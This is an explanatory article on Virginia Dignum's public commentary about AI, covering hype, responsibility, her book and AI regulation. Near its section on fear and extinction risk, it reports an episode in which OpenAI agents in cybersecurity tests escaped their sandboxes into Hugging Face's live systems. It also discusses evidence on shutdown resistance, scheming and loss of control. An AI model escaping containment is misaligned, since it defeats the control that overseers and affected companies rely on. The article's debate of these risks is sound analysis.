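# Virginia Dignum's public commentary on artificial intelligence

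## Who Virginia Dignum is and where she speaks

Virginia Dignum is a Portuguese computer scientist, professor of responsible artificial intelligence (AI) at Umeå University in northern Sweden, and author of *The AI Paradox* (2026), a book about AI for general readers. Since at least 2018 she has addressed the public in talks, essays, podcasts and comments to the press. She mainly argues that companies and commentators oversell AI, that people remain responsible for what AI systems do, and that the technology needs rules more than a halt.

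### Career and advisory posts

Dignum's first job, in 1986, was to build an AI system for planning subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once proposed giving a family a house where other people already lived. She told the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, for *Leading the way for ethical AI*, that the incident taught her how much depends on reliable data. She later worked for a large Dutch insurance company that was introducing expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Some of the resulting changes helped the staff and others were more troubling. On The Good Robot podcast, in *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022), she traced her interest in the social effects of AI to that job. According to her World Economic Forum author page, *Virginia Dignum*, she spent more than twelve years in consultancy and system development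 before she took her doctorate at Utrecht University in 2004. She then taught at Delft University of Technology and moved to Umeå in October 2018.

She often opens her public statements with this history, which is relevant because anyone who stayed in AI through the 1990s and 2000s has seen enthusiasm for the field collapse before. In a 2019 Portuguese essay, she recalled that people then saw AI researchers as failures who had lost touch with reality.

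She heads Umeå's AI Policy Lab, which studies how policy can manage AI's effects on society and runs workshops and courses for decision makers. The Wallenberg foundation partly funds the lab, and she advises the Wallenberg foundations on AI policy, according to her Umeå University staff page, *Virginia Dignum*.

Three advisory posts help explain why journalists call her. In 2018 the European Commission chose her as one of 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, drawn from universities, civil society and industry, as WASP, a Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems, reported in *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI*. The group wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In October 2023 the United Nations named 38 experts to its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and Dignum was the only one representing Sweden, according to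 Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023). She has also chaired the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, an international society of computing professionals, according to TU Wien's speaker page, *Virginia Dignum*.

### The basic terms

Dignum uses "responsible AI", the phrase in her job title, to mean an obligation on people rather than a property of the machine. She holds that identifiable people and institutions should answer for an AI system's purpose and for what it does. Her 2019 essay in Culturgest's *Inteligência Artificial*, a booklet for a debate series in Lisbon, defines responsible AI as human responsibility for developing intelligent systems in line with fundamental human values. She adds that an ethics checklist or an off switch does not fulfil that responsibility.

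In an interview about Sweden's AI strategy, *The AI agenda* from the state research institute RISE, she broke the idea into parts. The software and hardware must be reliable, the organisations behind them must be accountable when something goes wrong, and the development and use must be lawful, ethical and beneficial. She conceded that nobody can guarantee that a system won't conflict with human values, because people disagree about what those values mean. Fairness, for example, can mean equal access to resources or to opportunities, and the two can lead to very different results. She asks builders to state which meaning they chose and why.

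Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content after training on large amounts of data. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are generative AI systems trained on text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Dignum's public record divides fairly well into the periods before and after that release.

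### From engineers' values to corporate power

Dignum's early appearances dealt mostly with machines that make decisions about people and with the engineers who build them. In her slides *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2018, she used self-driving cars, automated factories and chatbots as examples. She asked who is responsible for a crash, how workers can learn new skills before they lose their jobs, and what happens when someone mistakes a bot for a person. TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum in VPRO series ‘Mind of the Universe’* (2018) announced an online course she taught that spring on whether robots in society are a blessing or a curse.

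Brussels was then looking for a European approach to AI. Dignum told the news outlet Politico that transparency has to go beyond the algorithm, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum in Politico about AI Ethics* (2018). She said companies should also disclose which data they trained it on, how they collected the data, and at what point humans took part in a decision. TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum op European Commission over What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) notes that the European Commission published her article on the definition of AI in August. NEXT Conference's liveblog, *Virginia Dignum* (2018), reports that at a technology conference a month later she said a new set of AI principles seemed to come out every day, and that in thirty years in the field she had never before heard the word "ethics" used, a change she welcomed.

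The Lisbon essay contains her most systematic statement from this period. She separates three places where ethics enters the work:

- Ethics by design means building some capacity for ethical reasoning into the system itself.
- Ethics in design covers the methods engineers use to analyse and evaluate what a system will do to the social structures it joins or replaces.
- Ethics for design covers the codes of conduct, standards and certification that bind developers and users.

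All of this is addressed largely to professionals, as is much of the Good Robot interview of May 2022. There she argued that developers should treat ethics as a requirement from the start of a project, alongside the usual software requirements, and that computer science courses should teach students about the social impact of what they build. Some Swedish coverage in those years was quite cheerful. The trade union magazine Akavia Aspekt published a long feature with her on AI and working life, and RISE pointed its readers to it under the line "AI will make our lives easier".

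ChatGPT appeared six months after the Good Robot interview. In June 2023 Dignum spoke at an event in Leiden where the speakers tried to separate sense from nonsense in "the current AI craze" (Leiden University, 2023). She asked whether AI ought to be human-like at all, and for whom its makers design it. When she joined the UN body that October, she said she wanted a balanced debate, without fear mongering or playing down either opportunities or challenges. Olsson (2024) reported on her guest lecture at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in *Virginia Dignum invited to the Vatican to lecture on AI*, and in September 2025 she lectured in Vienna.

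By then, scale and power had become leading themes in her commentary. In her *Responsible AI* slides, which are labelled 2025, Dignum (2026) questioned the idea that "more is better" in AI and called the current approach neither inevitable nor technically the best. In January 2026 she wrote that a few actors have disproportionate influence over how AI is developed, deployed and discussed.

The shift is in emphasis, though. The Lisbon essay of 2019 already raises the question of whether engineers build algorithms to maximise shareholders' profits or to distribute resources fairly, and the video description for her 2018 conference talk, *How to implement AI in a responsible way* (Dignum, 2018), raises the question of where the hype ends and the reality starts. The liveblog quotes her in 2018 as saying "It's not happening to us, we are making it happen", and the description of a 2026 podcast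 contains nearly the same words. But she has changed whom she expects to act. In 2018 she told consumers to choose AI services whose values matched their own, while in 2026 she talks mainly about governance, public participation and the incentives of companies.

### *The AI Paradox*

Princeton University Press published Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* on 17 February 2026. It has 220 pages and eight chapters, each built around a paradox. The first, the AI paradox, is the claim that the more AI can do, the more it shows what is irreplaceable in human intelligence. The other seven are the paradoxes of agreement, intelligence, justice, regulation, power, superintelligence and solution.

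Dignum (2026) explained the book's format in *The AI Paradox*, a January blog post with the same title. Forecasts about AI date quickly, she wrote, because forecasters expect too much of the near future and pay too little attention to what existing systems already do to society. A paradox lasts longer because it describes a tension that remains however the technology changes. On justice, for example, she argues that a system can show less measurable bias and still produce unjust outcomes if it ignores historical inequality. The format suits an author whose subject changes every few months, but it also makes the central thesis hard to test, because no new model can refute a tension that survives any technical progress.

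Dignum made writing the book part of its argument. She said in Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) that when text becomes abundant, depth becomes scarce and therefore valuable.

The book brought her a different sort of attention. The Nation (2026), an American political magazine, reviewed it in April, and so did the trade journal Kirkus Reviews (*The AI Paradox*). Umeå University also mentions interviews in The Guardian and coverage in The Atlantic. In July she was the guest on a Carnegie Council podcast about ethics and international affairs (*The Myth of AI Inevitability*, 2026). She also wrote more for general readers, including a 2026 article with Jason Tucker and Petter Ericson in the online magazine Tech Policy Press (Umeå University, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). She has contributed to the Progressive Post, the magazine of a European social democratic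 think tank (FEPS, *Virginia Dignum*). Above all, she now has a newsletter, *Thinking in Public*, where she responds to the news within days or weeks.

### The dated record, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Outlet | Format | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | VPRO series, via TU Delft | Online course (announcement) | Are robots in society a blessing or a curse? |
| 25 April 2018 | Politico, via TU Delft | Press comments (summary) | Transparency includes data and human involvement |
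| 29 August 2018 | European Commission, via TU Delft | Article (notice) | A definition of AI |
| September 2018 | NEXT Conference | Talk (liveblog paraphrase) | People make AI happen and can choose its values |
| 15 May 2019 | Culturgest, Lisbon | Debate and essay | Whatever a system's autonomy, people are responsible |
| About 2020–21 | RISE | Interview | Builders should state which values they chose |
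| 17 May 2022 | The Good Robot | Podcast (transcript) | Engineers build their own values into technology |
| June 2023 | Leiden University | Talk (summary) | Decide first what AI ought to be, and for whom |
| 26 October 2023 | Umeå University | Statement | Global governance should build on existing initiatives |
| October 2024 | Vatican, via Olsson | Lecture (news report) | Science and AI in the face of global challenges |
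| About 2024–25 | Esbri, by Gustafsson, in *Hello there! Virginia Dignum* | Interview | Small firms should ask how a system was trained and tested |
| 2025 | Dignum | Talk slides | The current approach to AI is not inevitable |
| January 2026 | Dignum's blog | Essay | The future of AI is a matter of choice |
| 4 March 2026 | Umeå University | Interview | Public debate about AI needs to mature |
| 25 May 2026 | Dignum's newsletter | Essay (summary) | What Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI gets right and misses |
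| 21 July 2026 | Carnegie Council | Podcast (summary) | AI does not simply happen to people |
| 31 July 2026 | Dignum's newsletter | Essay (summary) | Setting a pace for AI does not give it a direction |
| 20 August 2026 | Dignum's newsletter | Essay (summary) | What AI does to authorship |
| 12 September 2026 | Dignum's newsletter | Essay (summary) | Companies with control and no accountability are the danger |

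Seven of these nineteen entries date from the first nine months of 2026, as many as from 2018 to the release of ChatGPT. The comparison makes the book look a little better than it should, because Dignum published five of the seven herself, on her blog or in her newsletter, and her university published a sixth. Much of the increase is therefore due to her decision to write directly for the public.

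The change in the kind of attention she received is easier to credit to the book. Before 2026 her hosts were mostly universities, conferences, research bodies and public institutions, and the political press occasionally quoted her. Afterwards general magazines discussed her ideas at length, and reporters began asking her about the latest AI news. Some of the attention was unwelcome. In August PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), a Polish news item, reported an accusation that she had written a work with a chatbot. She says she wrote her September essay after journalists from at least five countries had asked her within a few days about AI "taking control".

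## What she says AI is, and her case against hype

When journalists asked Dignum in September 2026 whether AI was "taking control", she objected to the question before answering it. Her case against hype starts with the word "AI", which she thinks now covers so much that claims about it are hard to check.

### One word for many technologies

Dignum told the Carnegie Council podcast in July 2026 that people now use "AI" to mean anything, much as they used "digitalization" some years earlier. Yet she said they judge the whole field by its newest form, generative AI, and forget older methods that work from written rules, plans or models of cause and effect. She grants that these methods have their own problems, but considers them more transparent and easier to regulate than systems built on correlations in data.

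The term "artificial intelligence" has narrowed in everyday use. A writer in Communications of the ACM notes that when people at the writer's university mention it, they almost certainly mean generative AI. It is less clear that older methods are easier to govern in practice. Two of the scandals Dignum cites in her September 2026 essay in Thinking in Public, *No, AI will not kill us all*, involved quite simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes automatically and sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because of errors in its accounting program. Anyone can check an average, but that transparency did little for Robodebt's victims. In both scandals, people suffered because officials trusted the output and gave them no effective way to challenge it.

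Dignum has no single definition of AI. On the podcast she called it extremely difficult to define and offered what she called a gimmick: "AI is what AI cannot do yet." Chess programs, spam filters and digital maps were all called AI until they worked. Her April 2025 slides for *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World* come closer to a textbook definition, in which an AI agent has preferences over the outcomes of its actions and picks the actions that best serve those preferences. She adds that people reason in relationships and in context, hold inconsistent beliefs, and pursue goals that seem incompatible.

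Her public argument relies mostly on a third description of AI. Her February 2026 essay *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* describes AI systems as designed artefacts embedded in economic and political systems. From this description, readers can tell who is responsible for a system, but they learn little about what it can do, which is the subject of much of the argument over hype.

### Fluent language and intelligence

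Another 2025 version of the *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World* slides has the headings "AI is not intelligent" and "AI is not artificial". The second is partly wordplay, since "artificial" ordinarily means made by people. Her reasons for it are that people build AI for a purpose, that it depends on the labour of many, and that it uses natural resources. She wants to correct the idea that AI is immaterial and runs by itself. On the podcast she criticised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI for giving little space to the data workers behind these systems.

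Dignum makes testable claims about what AI is. She writes that language models work from correlations rather than causal mechanisms, and that they are incapable of moral thinking and "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". She sums up the principle by writing that "Manipulation of language is not a proxy for intelligence!"

Other writers have supplied evidence for that argument. An essay excerpted in beSpacific's *Large language mistake* cites neuroscience findings that human thinking is largely independent of language, and concludes that better models of language give little reason to expect intelligence like ours. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith says he thinks language models handle text the way Nigel Richards plays French-language Scrabble. Richards has won championships without knowing what the French words mean.

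On her *Responsible AI* slides, Dignum uses the ELIZA effect to explain why people are fooled. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding. She argues that companies design chatbots to seem empathic and always available, so users see intention in a statistical text generator and trust it. This is her main complaint about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines. In February she called over-trust the real danger, because institutions may hand decisions to systems that cannot understand the social consequences or take responsibility.

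Fluency is indeed weak evidence of intelligence, but that doesn't show that AI is not intelligent. That claim needs its own argument, and the neuroscience doesn't provide one. It shows that language and thought can be separate in human brains, but not what a program might have to learn to predict text well.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the positions by how people interpret the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some hold that language models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, others that they have passed but aren't intelligent, and others that they haven't passed. Dignum's principle fits either of the last two views, since on her account passing wouldn't prove that a machine is intelligent.

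Several academics reject her conclusion, although none of them names her. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer complains in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (2026) that critics who say a machine "does not understand" really mean "unlike me, it does not understand". His targets include the physicist Roger Penrose, who prefers the term "artificial cleverness". According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from machine learning theory and linguistics, answer yes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is closer to Dignum. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she credits AI with real achievements in mathematics, biology and weather prediction, but denies that a system that appears to understand language must understand it as people do.

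### Her claims of incapacity and recent results

Mathematics is a good test of these claims because a wrong proof is still wrong when it is fluently written. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of numbers. ChatGPT supplied the main logical breakthrough, and leading mathematicians verified it. The problem was one of many decades-old problems that language models solved within a few months. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review adds that large AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

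Settling an old mathematical question means working out what can and cannot be true, so if Dignum's claim about the possible and the impossible covers mathematics, these results contradict it. They also count against a common inference from how language models work. The writer in Communications of the ACM argued that models are unlikely to produce new ideas and insights because they generate text one word at a time, but in Price's case the new idea came from the model.

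She may have meant everyday judgement about the physical world, where the record is more mixed. The Communications of the ACM article points out that image generators had no underlying model of physics and often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The Nautilus article that describes Price's result also reports that some newer language models seemed less intelligent than older ones on a new test.

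This unevenness supports Dignum's warning about over-trust better than it supports her claims about what AI cannot do. A welfare office that uses a system thousands of times a day needs it to handle routine cases reliably, and the office cannot judge that reliability from the system's success on a mathematical problem.

None of these results bears on her claims about moral thinking and understanding. In February she wrote that AI systems don't participate in moral communities and don't experience responsibility or empathy. That might still be true even if a machine could prove every open conjecture. The results also don't bear on her questions about who controls data and computing power, which arguably become more pressing as the systems improve.

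This protection also limits her argument. If no performance could show that a machine understands, then no one can use its lack of understanding to predict what it will fail to do. Most of what Dignum calls hype is predictions about performance, such as which jobs AI will take over or which problems it will solve. To rebut those she needs evidence about performance, and in mathematics recent evidence has contradicted the sceptics.

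### The AI paradox

The same difficulty affects the paradox that gives her book its title, in which AI's progress reveals what is irreplaceable in people. If AI is always whatever machines can't do yet, as her gimmick definition has it, then what is irreplaceable in people is whatever machines haven't reached. Each advance shows the remainder more clearly but also makes it smaller, and this could continue indefinitely unless some human capacities are out of reach in principle. Dignum believes that some are. The paradox therefore depends on a substantive view of human intelligence, which her February essay describes as growing out of cooperation, shared norms and moral development, and as "relational before it is computational".

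Dignum gives another version on her *Responsible AI* slides: "the smarter it gets, the more we need human wisdom". This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on there being something machines can never do. A more capable system does more damage when people choose the wrong purpose for it, so choosing well matters more. The argument would weaken only if machines also became better than people at choosing purposes and people were content to let them choose.

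### AGI and collective intelligence

Dignum applies this relational view to artificial general intelligence (AGI). She told the Carnegie Council that companies sell AGI as the solution to all problems, and that the idea assumes one machine that does everything by itself and makes people replaceable. She compared it to building a god. If AGI means a system more intelligent than any one of us, she argued, "we do have this system already", because two people together are more intelligent than either alone. In this sense, a society that collaborates well is a superintelligence, and machines that support it would make it more powerful. She would rather see money and hope go into this kind of collaboration.

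Like Dignum, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that comparing AI with an individual's intelligence overlooks something essential about human intelligence.

The argument works as a criticism of loose definitions, since a good committee might be "more intelligent than any one of us." But people who worry about AGI usually have a higher standard in mind. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined collective superintelligence in 2014 as a system of many smaller intellects that performs far better than any existing thinking system across a wide range of general tasks. Present-day humanity doesn't meet that definition, because it can't perform far better than itself.

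More importantly, the reply doesn't address why people may fear AGI. They may worry that an employer will copy a program a million times and dismiss the staff, or that a system will pursue a goal nobody intended. Both could still happen in a well-organised society, though it might be better at preventing them. That is perhaps the best reading of Dignum's line that "Superintelligence is not our central challenge. Coordination is." On that reading, collective intelligence is a means of dealing with AGI, and how dangerous AGI would be remains an open question.

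Her picture of AGI as a single machine is also dated. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026), by Piergiuseppe Fortunato, describes around 1,200 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that exchanged tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure. Fortunato stresses that no single model explains what they did together. Machines can also form collectives, and Dignum's own reasoning implies that these may be more capable than any of their members.

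Her premise can also lead to a gloomier conclusion. *The other superintelligence*, an essay that likewise treats human groups as superintelligent, argues that countries often harm people and that no individual can stop a whole country, using the Second World War as its example. Dignum's hope therefore depends on her condition that people make "society and collaborations work well". She might accept the gloomier point, since concentrated corporate power is one of her main concerns.

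### The money behind the story

Dignum thinks hype persists because it pays. On the podcast she described a documentary clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that once the company has built powerful AI, it will ask the AI how to repay investors. She called this circular. She said the spending is so large that it is "probably completely impossible" for it ever to earn a return. It also draws on public money and pension funds, which then can't pay for other things. She concluded that the choices are "a huge gamble and definitely a pyramid scheme".

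Four months earlier, in *Is AI the new Tulip Mania?* (2026), she had been more careful. She compared the boom with the Dutch trade in tulip bulbs, which collapsed in 1637, but stressed that AI differs in having real uses in software, logistics, finance and drug discovery. She criticized the belief that the largest model will win and that scale equals intelligence. "This is not an engineering law; it is a belief system," she wrote. She added that if scale meant transformation, national statistics should show faster growth in output per hour worked, but they showed no clear effect from AI. She acknowledged the usual explanations for this, such as slow diffusion and poor measurement.

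The March version is easier to defend. A pyramid scheme pays early participants with later recruits' money and has no useful product, whereas her own March essay describes a technology that businesses already put to practical use. Investors may still not get their money back, so "gamble" is a fair word. "Pyramid scheme" is wrong unless it is only a figure of speech for gains that reach a few people.

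### Fear as the other side of hype

Dignum regards predictions of catastrophe as part of the same sales pitch. Her 2023 call for a UN debate without fear mongering, which Umeå University published, was an early sign of this view. She wrote the February essay after an interview with the historian Yuval Harari at Davos annoyed her, and she admitted that her first reaction had missed the right points. In the essay, she argues that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from bias, lost jobs and environmental harm. She says they also help powerful actors who benefit from urgency and deregulation, because a technology that might decide the fate of civilisation seems to justify a race.

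In September 2026, two AI researchers made the kind of claims Dignum objects to. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

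Dignum replied on 12 September in Thinking in Public. She wrote that a probability needs a model of the process, a set of comparable cases and data to calibrate against, and that extinction by AI has none of these. In her view, the published percentages are personal beliefs, usually from people with a professional or commercial stake. She added that there is no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI. She also sees no sign that AI systems are conscious or want anything, and nothing in their present design that could give them consciousness or desires.

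Her criticism of the numbers is largely sound, and the wide spread of estimates supports it. But it also applies to her own headline, because if nobody can assign a probability, nobody can say "No, AI will not kill us all." People also have to make decisions about unprecedented events without good statistics, and a rough estimate can be a reason for caution even when it isn't a measurement.

Philip Ball also argues from commercial interest in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed. Commercial interest explains some speakers' views better than others'. Coxon had just left the industry, and Olle Häggström, one of Sweden's best-known voices on the other side of the debate, is a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology. Häggström (2025), in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, told a symposium in Lund that how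 humanity handles AI is the largest and most urgent question it faces, ahead even of climate change.

Dignum argues that AI can contribute to a nuclear war only if a state has connected automated systems to its warning or launch chain and removed the human decision. She says AI poses a real risk by making the knowledge for biological weapons easier to get, but producing and releasing them are still physical steps that authorities can detect. Enslavement by machines would need an entity with goals of its own, and she says, "There is no such entity." She thinks the realistic trigger is a legitimate task that runs out of control, and cites the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading sent share prices plunging. She is more concerned about harm that has already happened, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where an automated risk system helped to brand tens of thousands of families as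 fraudsters, and some lost their homes or their children.

Much of this is compatible with what the worried researchers believe. Neither their concern nor Dignum's own illustration requires a conscious machine. She writes that an agent without limits on how it may reach its goal "will blindly follow the goal", like King Midas, who turned his food and his family to gold. That is close to the standard account of how an AI system could become dangerous. Dignum and these researchers disagree about whether engineers can set the limits and enforce them.

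Dignum thinks AI agents can be bounded, and points out that researchers on multi-agent systems have studied how to bound autonomous software for three decades. Her husband, Frank Dignum, started a workshop series on the subject in 1996. But much of that work assumes agents whose rules a programmer can write down, while today's agents run on language models, which get most of their behaviour from training. Dignum says that data-driven systems are less transparent and harder to govern than rule-based ones, which is a reason to doubt that the older solutions apply to today's agents.

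Her essay is most open to challenge on the evidence about shutdown and scheming. She says that reported cases come from constructed tests in which the behaviour is prompted, and that what researchers observe is "a pattern in text, not a decision". She also writes that agents "do not escape". The OpenAI episode that Fortunato describes did begin in cybersecurity tests, but the agents got out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dignum can fairly answer that people gave those agents their computing power and left the gaps they used, but whether the agents made a "decision" matters little to Hugging Face.

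Fortunato's explanation doesn't depend on machines having a will either. Each decision by an organisation to hand a task to an agent may be rational, but together these decisions can leave people with formal authority and no effective control. This worry about institutions is much like Dignum's, but it leads to a loss of control that she tends to treat as a fantasy invented for headlines.

Her full title, "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might", leaves more room for catastrophe than her argument does, though it attributes the risk to human decisions. In *Crunch Time for Humanity*, Häggström suggested in July 2026 that the deepest disagreement about AI may be between two views of what makes it dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics. Dignum thinks the danger comes from the people who deploy the systems. The researchers she criticises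 mostly agree that people are responsible, but doubt that having responsible people in charge would be enough to prevent the danger.

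## Human responsibility, and rules instead of a halt

Dignum responds to fears of losing control of AI by first pointing to the people who control it now. She told the Carnegie Council podcast in July 2026 that the public, and above all policymakers, treat AI a bit like the weather, assuming that it simply arrives and that governments can only deal with the consequences. She called this "completely wrong and false", arguing that AI is an artefact and its makers therefore have options, "starting with the option of not building it".

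### AI is not weather

Dignum had already made the comparison, including the umbrella, at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, according to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). She added there that people who stay out of the conversation leave someone else to decide for them. On the podcast, she said that a very small group makes most of the choices and that the inevitability narrative discourages everyone else from trying to change them. Kevin Maloney, the host, suggested that the narrative also gives companies moral cover for business decisions, and she agreed.

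The comparison is right about AI as a whole, but less so about any one person or company. A company can decline to build a system, but it can't stop its rivals from building one, and a small country has little more control over the decisions of American and Chinese companies than over the weather. People who call AI inevitable often mean that if we don't build it, someone else will, and pointing out that AI is man-made doesn't answer that argument.

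Dignum answers that the race is a story, "another type of inevitability" that people have learned to believe. She had objected to this story in 2023 because it implies a single finish line and only one direction to run in. Her objection may persuade a government to choose a different goal, but a company that expects to lose customers to a faster rival may be right. Not building is a real option only if the same decision binds all the competitors, so her premise leads fairly directly to a case for common rules.

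### Who must answer for what

Because people make AI, Dignum holds them accountable for what it does and for the earlier decision to let a system decide. She told The Good Robot in 2022 that AI can go wrong in two ways. Engineers may build it badly, for instance by leaving the requirements vague or choosing a fashionable technique that doesn't suit the problem. Or the people who use it may hide behind the excuse "sorry, the system says so".

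She added that engineers build their own values into a technology even when they don't notice. In March 2026 she told Umeå University that this happens when developers choose which data to collect, whose interests to put first, what to optimise and which trade-offs to accept.

In the interview with Gustafsson, Dignum applies this to small firms. Before using a system, the owner should ask what data its makers trained it on, how they tested it, whether it works in more than one context, and what happens if it crashes. If a firm buys a program to sort job applications, for example, the supplier has to answer for the data and the tests. But if the supplier tested it only on applications for office jobs and the firm uses it to hire drivers, the firm has to answer for that. The firm also can't tell a rejected applicant that the program made the decision, because the firm chose to use it.

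The firm may not get useful answers, however. Dignum conceded to Gustafsson that it is still hard to judge the quality of AI systems, and a small customer can't force a large supplier to explain itself. Often there is also a third company between them. Digital Watch reports that Eltjo Poort of the IT consultancy CGI said at the 2025 forum that the EU's AI Act deals at length with companies that provide or deploy AI, but leaves a gap around consultants who fit systems together. Dignum's principle is that somebody must answer for the harm, but it is largely up to contracts and law to specify who.

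### Whether to use AI at all

Dignum wants people to ask whether AI is the best option before they divide up responsibility for a system. She calls this "question zero." At the 2025 forum she said people should use AI because they ought to, rather than because they can, and should know when not to use it.

Dignum told The Good Robot that if a system decides on a credit score, a court case or a diagnosis, and experts can't understand why it suggests a particular decision, people should think hard before using it. She did not ask for a ban, and said that as an AI researcher she believes AI can be improved.

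The 2022 test is probably too strict as a rule, because it assesses only the machine. Judges and doctors can't always fully explain their decisions either, and an opaque system that makes fewer mistakes than a tired doctor might be the better choice. The 2025 version is better because "best option" requires a comparison. Her colleague Jason Tucker gave an example at the same session, saying that governments divert money from chronically underfunded public healthcare into AI in the hope of a "magic pill". The relevant comparison there is with the nurses and equipment the same money could pay for.

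Dignum applies the same reasoning to speed. On the podcast she asked why people want to do more in less time, and said that each gain in efficiency only moves the goalposts. Indigenous communities had recently told her that people who do only what they need to do still have time to appreciate what they have. She would like "more purposeful and slow development". She didn't discuss the people a delay would harm, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find. Her wish for slower development is also surprising, since she opposed a pause.

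### The Pope's encyclical as a test case

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal papal letter on moral and social teaching) to make AI its central subject. Dignum assessed it in a blog essay, *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The essay has no byline, but Maloney quoted it to Dignum on the podcast as her own.

She praised the Pope for treating AI governance as a problem of private power, since the companies driving AI have more resources than many states. She also welcomed his attention to autonomous weapons and his description of truth as a common good. She thought his language of dignity and solidarity could reach communities that regulators don't, particularly in the Global South. But she found that he offered little practical guidance, for example on how to regulate the algorithms that amplify content or how to fund independent public media.

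Her comments on weapons are less consistent than the rest. She calls the removal of human judgement from killing one of the most urgent problems in AI governance, but she also writes that a missile guided by algorithms is not categorically different from other weapons. If the algorithm chooses the target, the missile does differ, because it removes the human judgement she is worried about losing.

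Dignum mainly criticizes the encyclical for reacting to AI as if its arrival were inevitable. She writes that Leo asks how to steer AI but never asks whether some systems should exist at all, who should build them, how fast, and with what democratic mandate. On the podcast she said that even the heading "Remaining Human" sounds defensive. She also thought he made AI too central, since people in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria have more urgent problems.

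Some of this criticism is unfair to the Pope. Leo XIV (2026) writes in *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* that "technology is never neutral" because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This is very close to Dignum's own position, and it does not treat AI as a natural force. Her narrower complaint still holds, because someone can believe that people shape AI and never consider refusing it. Salesian Bulletin's *Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a Catholic news summary, likewise assumes that AI will shape the future.

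Other critics thought Leo's encyclical understated AI's significance. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* called its language soft compared with the Vatican's January 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*, which discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. Dignum disagrees with Transformer about the danger, but she too thinks Leo asks too little of the AI industry.

She also objected to the speakers chosen for the launch. She wrote that they came from theology and industry, with nobody from civil society or the communities that AI harms, and very few people from the Global South. The text itself may be broader than the panel. Hedges (2026) notes in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* that it raises questions about work, slavery and social justice.

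The podcast overstated the AI company Anthropic's role in the encyclical, at least on the evidence given. Maloney introduced the encyclical as a "co-document" that was "heavily influenced by Anthropic". Dignum said that Anthropic had helped to develop it, but then admitted she didn't know whether to call this a partnership or a support role. In her May essay, she had claimed only that having an Anthropic co-founder on the launch panel could look like an endorsement.

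Accounts of the launch support only the smaller claim. A member of the same panel, writing in Durham University's *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026), lists Chris Olah of Anthropic as a fellow panellist. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, report that Olah admitted at the launch that companies like his need moral guidance. The Holy See published the text as Leo's letter alone. Encyclicals carry the Pope's name whoever helps with them, so this proves little about who advised him, but neither Maloney nor Dignum offered evidence that Anthropic worked on the text.

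Her wider worry about access is better supported. The Durham article describes a decade of talks between the Vatican and the technology industry, including a series of closed-door conferences called the Minerva Dialogues.

### The rules she wants

Dignum set out her policy case most fully in *Future-proofing AI*, after the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 14 June 2023. She welcomed a comprehensive European framework but warned against a narrow definition of AI, because a person harmed by an automated decision doesn't care whether it came from a sophisticated algorithm or a simple spreadsheet. She also pointed out that many existing laws apply to AI, and that risk depends on use, since the same model can summarise a newspaper article or give medical advice.

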